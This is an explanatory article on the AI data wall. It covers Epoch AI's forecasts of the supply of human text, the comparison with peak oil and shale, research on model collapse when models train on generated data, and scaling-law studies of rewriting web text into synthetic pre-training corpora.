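# Synthetic data and model collapse as responses to the AI data wall

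## The data wall and the comparison with oil

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has produced, wholly or in part. Large language models have learned mostly from human-written text on the public web, and their training sets have grown much faster than the supply of such text. The data wall is the point at which a training run needs more human text than exists, or than a developer can obtain. Researchers disagree about whether synthetic data can get models past it. In some experiments, models got worse when trained on earlier models' output, which is called model collapse, but some developers train on large quantities of generated text and report good models. Optimists compare the data wall to the decline in US oil production, which lasted decades before shale raised output to a record.

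### Why training needs so much text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about 0.8 words. During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through trillions of tokens, predicting the next one at each position. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it and developers can use as much as they can find.

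Developers measure how well this has worked by computing the model's test loss, its average prediction error on text it did not train on. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

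Test loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and training sets grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, has the form

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the training set grow, but slowly: both exponents came out at around 0.3, so halving either term takes roughly a tenfold increase.

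Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The best choice under this law is to increase both together as the budget grows, at around 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of $C$ operations therefore requires $D = \sqrt{20C/6}$ tokens of text, which means that a hundred times more computation requires ten times more text.

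A developer without more text can still enlarge the model, but the last term of the formula does not shrink, and it eventually makes up most of the loss that further training could have removed.

### Epoch AI's forecast

The standard estimate of how much text there is comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that, if trends continue, a single training set will match that stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval).

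The full paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first posted in 2022 and rewrote for the new forecast, starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. A page holds around 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds some 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

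The paper then adjusts for quality and repetition. Much web text is too poor to help a model, and from other teams' filtering experiments the paper infers that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. A model can also go through the same text more than once, and each further pass (an "epoch") adds something, though less than new text would. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its original size. The paper caps this at 5 because the higher figures would need a wastefully large number of passes.

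The discount for quality and the bonus for repetition nearly cancel, so the effective stock is not far from the raw one. But the 300 trillion effective tokens include repeated uses of the same text. Applying only the quality discount to the median raw stock leaves between 50 trillion and 200 trillion distinct tokens good enough to train on.

When the stock runs out depends on demand. The paper projects demand by averaging the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4 times a year, with a projection from computing budgets. Its median estimate is that demand will meet supply in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, for which the square-root formula above gives roughly 400 trillion tokens. Developers could exhaust the stock sooner because they often train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on more text than the 20-to-1 ratio implies. Epoch projects that exceeding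 the ratio by a factor of 5 would exhaust the stock by 2027, and that a factor of 100 would have exhausted it by 2025. Meta's Llama 3 70B exceeded it by a factor of 10.

Even after hitting the data wall, with the training set fixed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still use larger models to achieve gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computation before progress levelled off.

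The exact years in these forecasts are not very reliable. Epoch's 2022 forecast had high-quality text running out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues then raised their estimate of the supply of good text about fivefold, because carefully filtered web text turned out to rival books and papers, and by another two to five times because training on the same text repeatedly worked. The estimate grew because developers had learned to use more of the existing text.

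### Where the forecast stands in 2026

Epoch does not appear to have published a newer estimate of the stock, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites the range from 2026 to 2032, a period that has already begun.

Epoch AI's list of training sets runs from less than half a trillion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. Epoch gives the growth rate for language models as 3.7 times a year. At that pace the largest sets of mid-2026 would have held well over 100 trillion tokens, and the sizes that developers have disclosed are nowhere near it. The Chinese company Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, though the same text would come to over 15 trillion with other developers'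 ways of cutting text into tokens, which shows how rough such comparisons are. Four of the six models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and the largest of the six saw 15.1 trillion. (Epoch's list does give 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But it mixes disclosed figures with estimates, and a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day stands at 23 trillion, so this entry deserves little weight.)

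These figures also overstate the amount of human text. The K2 Team made about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training.

No disclosed training set comes close to 300 trillion tokens. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their training sets, according to Stanford HAI, so one of them may have already trained on most of the usable web without outsiders knowing.

The disclosed figures may have stopped climbing simply because developers who publish their data have less computing power. It may also be that good text runs short long before text as a whole does, and some of these developers' choices fit this explanation. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training on a public web collection already sorted by quality, with the best parts repeated several times and the large middling part left out. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026)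 describes two models trained on four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, because its developers had found earlier that this can beat a single pass through a larger, lower-quality collection. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens no longer looks small if the right comparison is with the 50 trillion to 200 trillion distinct tokens worth training on.

Repeating data also stops helping eventually. In an experiment in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a small model trained repeatedly on the same 0.4 billion tokens of human text until it stopped improving. By then it had seen 5.5 billion tokens, counting repeats, which were equivalent to 2.9 billion effective tokens. It averaged 43.6% on nine benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for the same model trained on as much fresh text as it could use.

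The stock of human text may also grow more slowly than the web. Epoch assumed growth of 0% to 10% a year. Stanford HAI cites an analysis in which the company Graphite found that AI generated just over half of newly published online content by January 2025. A developer who collects the newest pages will therefore unintentionally collect much synthetic data.

### Peak oil and shale

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver that AI had reached "peak data". According to McKay's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, Sutskever compared training data to fossil fuel. He argued that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet", so pre-training in its current form would end.

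The phrase plays on "peak oil". In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970 and then decline. Production peaked in 1970, and the forecast looked very accurate for more than thirty years. But the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026) that shale reversed the long decline in 2008, and that output reached a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025.

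Geologists knew long before 2008 that shale held oil, but extracting it cost more than the oil would sell for. Oil that is profitable to extract only with new methods or at higher prices is called unconventional, and it is why "how much oil is left" has no fixed answer. Higher prices and better methods can each make more oil worth extracting. In 2025, US production rose even though the price of a barrel fell from $77 to $65, because producers got more oil out of each well.

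The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because burning oil destroys it, whereas a training run leaves the text intact for the next one. The shortage is of text that a model has not yet been trained on, relative to demand that has more than doubled every year. Still, Epoch's estimate grew when it was revised, much as oil reserves grow when methods improve.

Ferguson and Levin (2024), in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, use this history to argue for optimism. They agree with the sceptics that the industry is about to run out of cheap data. But they argue that data, like oil, varies in how much it costs to extract and refine, and that developers will be able to pay for more expensive data as AI becomes more profitable. Their examples are undigitised handwritten archives, unlabelled video, company databases, medical records, and things nobody currently records, such as surgeons' hand movements.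 By their account, these reserves are orders of magnitude larger than what developers have used so far.

Some of this has already happened. OpenAI has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on licences, and in May 2025 the *New York Times* licensed its content to Amazon. The argument's weak point is how fast demand grows. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Even if privacy and the law allowed developers to use all of it, that would delay the data wall by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write is a worse option, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Much of the remaining data may not teach a language model very much, and its size in bytes does not measure how useful it would be for training.

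Ferguson and Levin also expected China's surveillance state to give Chinese firms larger and richer datasets. Two years later, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) described a shortage, so a country can evidently have a lot of data and still have too little text to train on. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, and Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028.

### What kind of resource is synthetic data?

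Ferguson and Levin mention synthetic data and self-play only near the end of their article, where they liken both to alternative energy, which reduces the need for oil without adding to the reserves. In self-play, a model generates its own experience by playing against itself or setting itself problems. Shale would also be a natural comparison for synthetic data, and the choice matters because the two comparisons imply different limits.

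Synthetic data can be compared to a new oil deposit, but it is unclear what generated text would contain that the model had not already learned from human text. If generated text did add to the stock much as human text does, the data wall would more or less disappear, because volume is not a constraint. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

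Synthetic data could instead be like better refining, which adds no oil but gets more useful fuel from each barrel. A model might restate a badly written page so that another model learns more from it, or a strong model might pass on what it has learned to a weaker one. Like repetition, this would stretch the stock of data by some factor, and the size of that factor would matter most.

Synthetic data is like a different energy source from oil if it lets a model learn from something other than human text. A chess program that plays against itself learns from who won, which the rules of the game determine, and a model that attempts proofs can learn from a proof checker. This kind of training is not obviously limited by the supply of human text, but it requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and no such test exists for most of what people write about.

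Which reading of the oil comparison fits may well differ from one method to the next. It depends on whether the generated data teaches a model anything that the original data did not, and whether the gain justifies the computation needed to produce it. A developer could have used the same computation to train a larger model or to make another pass through the human text. This is easy to overlook because generated text looks free next to a newspaper licence.

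## When training on generated data makes models worse

Training on generated text may make a model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before, and the models deteriorated. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data produced by one generation of models pollutes the training set of the next. In early model collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the distribution, the rare cases in the data. In late model collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

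### How rare cases disappear

According to Shumailov and colleagues, the main cause is sampling error. A finite training set leaves some things out, and a model trained on it cannot recover them. Two other kinds of error can add to this. The model may be too simple to represent its data (a single bell curve cannot fit data with two humps, however much data there is), and the training procedure may have biases that persist even with unlimited data.

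Sampling error alone is enough to eliminate rare cases. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and a case makes up a fraction $q$ of the original data. If the first model generates $M$ examples to train its successor, the chance that none of them contains the case is $(1-q)^M$. A 1-in-1,000 case is therefore missing from 1,000 examples about 37% of the time, and a 1-in-10,000 case about 90% of the time. The successor gives a missing case a probability of zero, so no later generation can bring it back. A case that survives runs a similar risk in the next generation. Eventually only one case remains. Each case's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data, so the 1-in-1,000 case has a 99.9% chance of disappearing.

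Total collapse may be a very long way off, though. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the expected number of generations until only one case is left is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. For web-scale datasets, they estimate trillions of generations. Total collapse by this route is therefore not a practical worry, but a case that appears only once or twice in the data can vanish in a single generation. Real language models are also less prone to this loss than the calculation implies, since they never give a continuation a probability of exactly zero and can write things that were not in their training data.

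Shumailov and colleagues also prove a theorem about bell curves. They fit a mean and a variance to some data, draw a sample of fixed size from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to that sample, and repeat. With probability 1 the variance shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the tails are lost. Each refit moves the mean by a random amount, whose expected square after the first fit is the original variance divided by the sample size. With samples of 100, the typical drift after 100 generations would be about one standard deviation.

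### The experiment with a language model

To test this on text, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a pre-trained model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is small for a language model. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a narrower dataset, a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the test loss, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the training set, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the chain for nine generations.

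Models trained without any of the original data lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity on real text. Degradation was minor when a random 10% of the original data was included in every generation, though this setting also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the 10% may not explain all of the improvement. As the theory predicts, later models produced more text to which the first model gave a high probability. But they also produced some text that the first model never would have. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

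The method of generating text probably made the narrowing worse. The researchers used beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations (here, five) and favours the most probable. This cuts off much of the tail before the next model is trained, whereas drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities would keep more of it.

The experiment shows that a real language model can degrade noticeably within a few generations when it gets no fresh text. It is weak evidence of how fast a large model would degrade if developers pre-trained it from scratch on trillions of tokens, most of which did not come from its immediate predecessor. The models in this chain also may not have kept getting worse. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the 2023 version of the paper, perplexity rose, fell back a little and settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

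### Replacing the old data or keeping it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most of these experiments discard the old data at each generation. They compared this method, which they call replacing, with accumulating, in which each generation's output is added to the original data and all earlier output. Accumulating is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages remain when a new model comes out.

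The experiments used language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, pre-trained on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the original data was synthetic. For the smallest model, test loss started at 1.82. By the fourth generation, it had risen to 2.39 when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, but had fallen to 1.74 when the new data was added to the earlier data. After ten generations of replacement, it had reached 2.91. The larger models followed the same pattern.

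The damage from replacing data depended heavily on how the models generated text. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens more strongly, raised the fourth-generation loss to 5.82 when data was replaced but left it at 1.75 when data accumulated. Beam search narrows output in a similar way, which is another reason to think it exaggerated the damage in the wikitext2 experiment.

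The falling loss does not show that the generated stories taught the models something new, because by the fourth generation the training set was four times as large, so training also lasted four times as long. A smaller run, on a fifth of the stories, allows a fairer comparison. One pass through the original stories gave a loss of 2.56, and accumulating three sets of generated stories reduced it to 2.28. Repeating the original data worked much better, as three passes through the original stories alone gave a loss of 1.99 with less computation.

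The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. In models that generate the shapes of molecules, loss rose when generated data replaced the earlier data and stayed roughly constant when it was added to the earlier data. In models that generate images of faces, replacing the data eventually produced essentially the same face over and over. Accumulating data slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it. Test error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses, so the tail of the distribution can shrink even when the original data is kept.

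Linear regression shows why keeping old data matters so much. A model fits $d$ coefficients to $T$ examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After training on real data, its expected error is

$$c = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

The fitted model then labels the same inputs again, with new noise of the same size, and the next model is trained on these labels. On average, the new labels equal the fitted model's predictions, so only the noise makes the next model's fit different.

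If the new labels replace the old ones, the noise of every generation moves the fit by the full amount, and the error after $n$ generations is $cn$. If they accumulate, the labels of generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the data when they arrive, so their noise moves the fit only $1/i$ as far. The error is a squared distance, so generation $i$ contributes $c/i^2$, and the total is

$$c\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.645\,c$$

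Accumulating helps here in two ways, by enlarging the dataset and by keeping the original data. To separate these effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a dataset that grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The noise then averages out over $i$ times as many examples, so generation $i$ adds $c/i$ to the total, which grows like $\log n$, slowly but without limit. With $c = 0.1$, the three methods compare as follows.

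| Training data | Error after $n$ generations | $n=10$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | $cn$ | 1.0 | 10 |
| Growing, but all from the latest model | $c(1+1/2+\dots+1/n)$ | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Accumulating | $c(1+1/4+\dots+1/n^2)$ | 0.155 | 0.163 |

The same control on TinyStories gave a fourth-generation loss of 2.18, better than replacing the data but still worse than the starting loss of 1.82. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an all-synthetic dataset can avoid this degradation if it grows faster than linearly, but that would mean generating more and more text just to keep the model from getting worse.

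Accumulating data also doesn't improve the model in the regression. The error rises from $c$ after training on real data to $1.25c$ one generation later, and it never comes back down. A model's own unfiltered output contains no new information about the right coefficients, so keeping the old data limits the harm but doesn't help developers get past the data wall.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern the model's average error on real data: it rises catastrophically, it rises at all, or it rises without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's output: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole categories of data vanish or blur together, its tail disappears, or it starts to include things unlike anything in the real data. The last is a change in the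 scaling law, so that adding data helps less than expected.

Researchers define model collapse in many ways, so they can agree on a result and still disagree about whether a model collapsed. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of image generators on real faces plus a growing set of generated ones. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase as collapse, so they concluded that keeping the real data only delayed it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that keeping the real data had prevented collapse, because they defined collapse as error that grows without limit.

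Schaeffer and colleagues expect that under realistic conditions average error will not explode, but models will lose some of the rare cases in the tail of the distribution, with no clear estimate of how many or how fast. Schaeffer and one of these colleagues also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so their verdict is not neutral. Still, their concession about the tail is consistent with the faces that lost their glasses. Average test loss is poor at detecting this problem because rare cases contribute so little to it.

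### When a small share of generated data sets a limit

Developers need more than an error that stays bounded. They need it to keep falling as they add data, and Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, show that generated data can prevent this even when real data is present. They analyse one round of linear regression on a mixture in which a fraction $p$ of the examples is synthetic. The real and synthetic labels follow different rules, and the average squared gap between them is $\delta^2$. With many more examples than coefficients, the error is approximately

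$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T} + p^2\delta^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so their sum levels off at $p^2\delta^2$ unless the synthetic share goes to zero. A share of 1% is enough to cause this, as Dohmatob and colleagues stress, but the limit is then only $0.0001\delta^2$. If $\sigma^2$ and $\delta^2$ both equal 1, the first term stays larger than the second until there are 10,000 examples per coefficient. At a share of 50%, the limit is $0.25\delta^2$, which is 2,500 times as large.

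The formula also gives a rough test of when generated data is worth adding. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 100 real examples per coefficient, the error is 0.01. Adding the same number of synthetic examples cuts the first term to 0.005 but adds $0.25\delta^2$, so the total falls only if $\delta^2$ is below 0.02. The synthetic data therefore helps in this case only if the source of its labels has less than twice the error of a model trained on the real data alone.

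This result assumes that $\delta^2$ stays fixed as the dataset grows. That assumption is reasonable for a developer who scrapes the output of an old, weak chatbot. It does not hold for the chains in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, where larger datasets also make the generating models more accurate, so the two results are compatible. The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on mixtures of original and generated children's stories, the generated data slowed improvement, but they only "expect" that improvement would eventually stop. They did see error level off in small networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

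Later theory has narrowed the conditions under which the limit applies. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) obtain the same $p^2\delta^2$ limit when training mixes real and synthetic examples at random. The limit disappears if training uses all the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards, because the real data gradually corrects the starting point that the synthetic data provides. But the proof assumes that the amount of real data can grow without bound, which the data wall rules out. With a fixed stock of human text, part of the gap would remain.

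Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, go beyond regression to a broad class of models and let data accumulate until the real share approaches zero. They prove that the models stay close to the truth as long as each generation contributes enough examples, and the number needed grows very slowly with the number of generations. The proof requires that the models vary smoothly with their parameters and, more importantly, that some setting of the parameters matches the real distribution exactly. This excludes models that are too simple for their data. They also construct artificial examples that violate their smoothness and regularity conditions. In one, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though the original data is still in the training set. They believe neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

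The most optimistic-sounding result is that a single real data point can be enough to prevent collapse. It comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026 with Di Sarra as an additional author. The paper studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. Such a model collapses if it is trained by the standard method on only its own output. Adding one outside data point in each generation can prevent this, no matter how much generated data surrounds it. A 2026 King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, says this works "in all cases", but the paper says it depends on the model and on the outside data.

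A model can also avoid collapse in this sense and still be very inaccurate. Without outside data, a chain of models of a fair coin, each trained on flips generated by the last, ends with a model that always predicts heads or always predicts tails. With one real flip per generation, the chain no longer gets stuck, but the formula that Jangjoo and colleagues derive implies that in the long run the model's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With 100 real flips per generation, that probability stays around one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. As long as generated flips greatly outnumber real ones, the spread depends almost entirely on the number of real flips. A single real data point per generation also does almost nothing to preserve rare cases, since a 1-in-1,000 case would appear in the real data only about once in a thousand generations.

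### AI text on the open web

Estimates of how much web text AI has written depend on which part of the web is sampled. Graphite's figure of just over half covers only newly published content. Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI wrote up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. Such estimates rely on detection software, which mislabels some human text as AI-written and some AI text as human-written. AI's share of new pages is also much higher than its share of everything a developer can collect, which includes decades of older pages.

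Web text also differs from the chains in the experiments because it comes from many different models, and because people choose what to publish and often edit it first. This is a weak form of the filtering that later methods do deliberately. *Language Generation with Replay*, a 2026 conference paper, lists ways developers respond to the problem, including cleaning their data, watermarking generated text (adding hidden marks that make it detectable), setting explicit policies on synthetic data, and ignoring the problem.

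Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, who released the FineWeb dataset in 2024, trained small models on individual web crawls from different years. This is a rough test of whether AI text on the web is already making new models worse. Phrases typical of ChatGPT had become more common in the recent crawls, but the models trained on those crawls did no worse on benchmarks. However, the newest crawls date from 2024, and benchmark averages would not reveal the loss of rare cases.

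## Rewriting and distillation as sources of training text

A simple argument from information theory seems to rule out useful synthetic data altogether. Processing data cannot add information about the data's source. Suppose $W$ is the world, $X$ is human text about it, and $Y$ is anything a computer derives from $X$. Then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model's output is a case of $Y$, because the model itself came from processing human text. And if a text holds no new information, a learner gains nothing from it. Synthetic text would then be useless to anyone who already has the human text.

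The inequality is a theorem, and adding randomness to the generation doesn't get around it, since random numbers carry no information about the world. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead reject the last premise, that a learner gains nothing without new information. The theorem concerns an observer with unlimited computation, who would see everything the text implies, but real learners have limited computation. The rules of chess are short and in principle determine the best move in every position, yet the program AlphaZero needed thousands of hours of computation, playing against itself, to learn to play well.

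Epiplexity is their measure of what a limited learner can find. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$ and assign probabilities to the data, take the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

which is the program's length in bits plus the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with the program's help. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity, and the second term is whatever still looks random at that level of computation. Processing can increase either one. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of black and white cells would look after 48 updates under a fixed rule. The models mastered rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as training continued, although the three rules are equally short and take equally long to run. So computation can create something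 worth learning, but it often doesn't.

On this view, a rewrite can help by spelling out what a text only implies. If a page gives the years in which a bridge opened and closed, a rewrite can state how long the bridge was in use. It adds no new facts about the world, so it cannot state who designed the bridge unless the page or the rewriter's own training text contained the name. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

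The model that rewrites a page has usually trained on far more than that page, so it can add facts that are new to the model trained on the rewrite. When rewriting helps in an experiment, the gain may come from text that is easier to learn from or from knowledge the rewriter added.

### Rewriting and its cost

To rewrite a corpus, a developer gives a model one document at a time and asks it to rewrite the document, for example as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. The developer often asks for several versions of each document. The developer then pre-trains a new model from scratch on a mixture of originals and rewrites. In one example from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method became a question about where the method came from, followed by the answer.

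Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained only on rewritten web pages learned no faster than models trained on the original pages, but a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone when there was plenty of data. Training only on textbook chapters that a model had written from keywords, without a source document, gave notably worse results. The web pages were unfiltered, which favours rewriting, because a rewriter told to imitate Wikipedia also cleans up bad pages.

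The speed-up also ignores the cost of writing the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it:

$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, $R$ is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and $N_r$ is the number of parameters in the rewriter. For each rewritten token, the rewriter uses about $2N_r$ operations to read the source and $2N_r$ to write. If the two models are the same size and half the tokens are rewrites, the second term is $2ND$, so generation adds a third to the training compute. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter rewriter. If a third of the training tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model were rewrites, generation would take about 1.6 times as much compute as training, and a speed-up of 5 to 10 times would shrink to between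 2 and 4, unless the developer reused the rewrites for other models.

Roberts and colleagues then fitted a scaling law in which rewrites change the loss that a model would reach with unlimited size and data, but not how quickly it approaches that loss. In their first set of experiments, human text was plentiful and the rewriter was SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. The best share of rewrites for general text rose from under 10% at $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations to 32% at $10^{22}$, because the rewriter stayed the same size while the new model grew. For the largest run, which trained a 22-billion-parameter model, the formula implies that generating the rewrites took less than 2% as much compute as training.

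That model was trained with about a tenth as much computation as its rewriter. It had a lower loss than the rewriter on 10 of 16 text sources, but not on average. The losses below are in bits per byte, another scale for test loss where lower is better.

| Text source | New model, no rewrites | New model, 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Scientific papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
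| Cleaned web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Program code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

A model trained on rewrites can evidently outperform the rewriter. But the model trained without rewrites also beats the rewriter on Wikipedia and web pages, where adding rewrites barely changes the loss. Program code alone accounts for a third of the average improvement. The rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on collections of code that the human text in this experiment lacked, so much of the gain seems to come from knowledge in SmolLM2's own training data.

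### Rewriting a fixed stock of text

A second set of experiments simulates the data wall more closely. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. Their rewriter was the same size as the model they wanted to train and was pre-trained on a single pass through those tokens. They then fine-tuned it to follow instructions, using 7 million tokens of rewrites by a much stronger model, GLM-5.2.

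Mixtures of original and rewritten text beat the best run on originals alone at every model size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest budget, equivalent to 24 passes through the original text, the 3-billion-parameter model trained without rewrites overfitted badly and finished at 1.512 bits per byte, though its best saved version had reached 1.241. The best mixture, with 71% rewrites, reached about 1.165, 6% lower than that saved version. Rewrites alone gave 1.264, so including the originals still helped. The true gain may be smaller than 6%, because a run without rewrites might do better if it were planned to be short from the start. On question answering, rewrites helped only at budgets above six passes.

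The 7 million outside tokens let in little outside information, though perhaps not a negligible amount. When Roberts and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter rewriter more instruction training, the average loss of models trained on its output fell by another 0.046, and four fifths of that drop came from program code and one broad web collection. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) avoids instruction-tuned teachers entirely. A model generates its own extra pre-training text from a fixed human corpus, and this still improves its basic capabilities.

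*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* offers the most favourable estimate of how far rewriting can stretch the stock of human text. Its rewriters were trained with reinforcement learning to produce text that was well written, faithful to the source and aimed at whatever the new model had not yet learned. Given a tenth of the human text that their size called for, models trained this way got 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as models that repeated the original. The largest of these models had 2 billion parameters and 4 billion tokens of human text. If the same gain held at full scale, and training sets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would postpone the data wall by one to two years.

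The factor may not hold at full scale. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) replaced $D$ in the usual scaling law with $D + \eta D'$, where $D'$ is the number of paraphrased or repeated tokens and $\eta$ is the value of one such token relative to a fresh one. They found that $\eta$ falls as models grow, and that the total benefit levels off as developers add more paraphrases. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, repetition worked better than paraphrasing for models above about 190 million parameters. They project that paraphrasing stops helping at around 7 billion parameters, based on extrapolation from models of at most 600 million.

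Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as a counterexample, but that model had all the fresh text it could use and a rewriter with more knowledge of code. Their experiments with 5 billion tokens are a fairer test, but they only go up to 3 billion parameters. The choice of test text may also explain some of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from the corpus they trained on, where rewrites can help least, while Roberts and colleagues averaged over sources that their corpus covered unevenly.

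### Training on synthetic text alone

The most ambitious use of rewriting leaves the original texts out of the training data. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A helper model writes questions about each passage, varying the difficulty, the language and the kind of person asking. Another helper uses the passage and a related one to write out its reasoning and an answer to each question. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that models trained on the corpus don't learn to answer every question.

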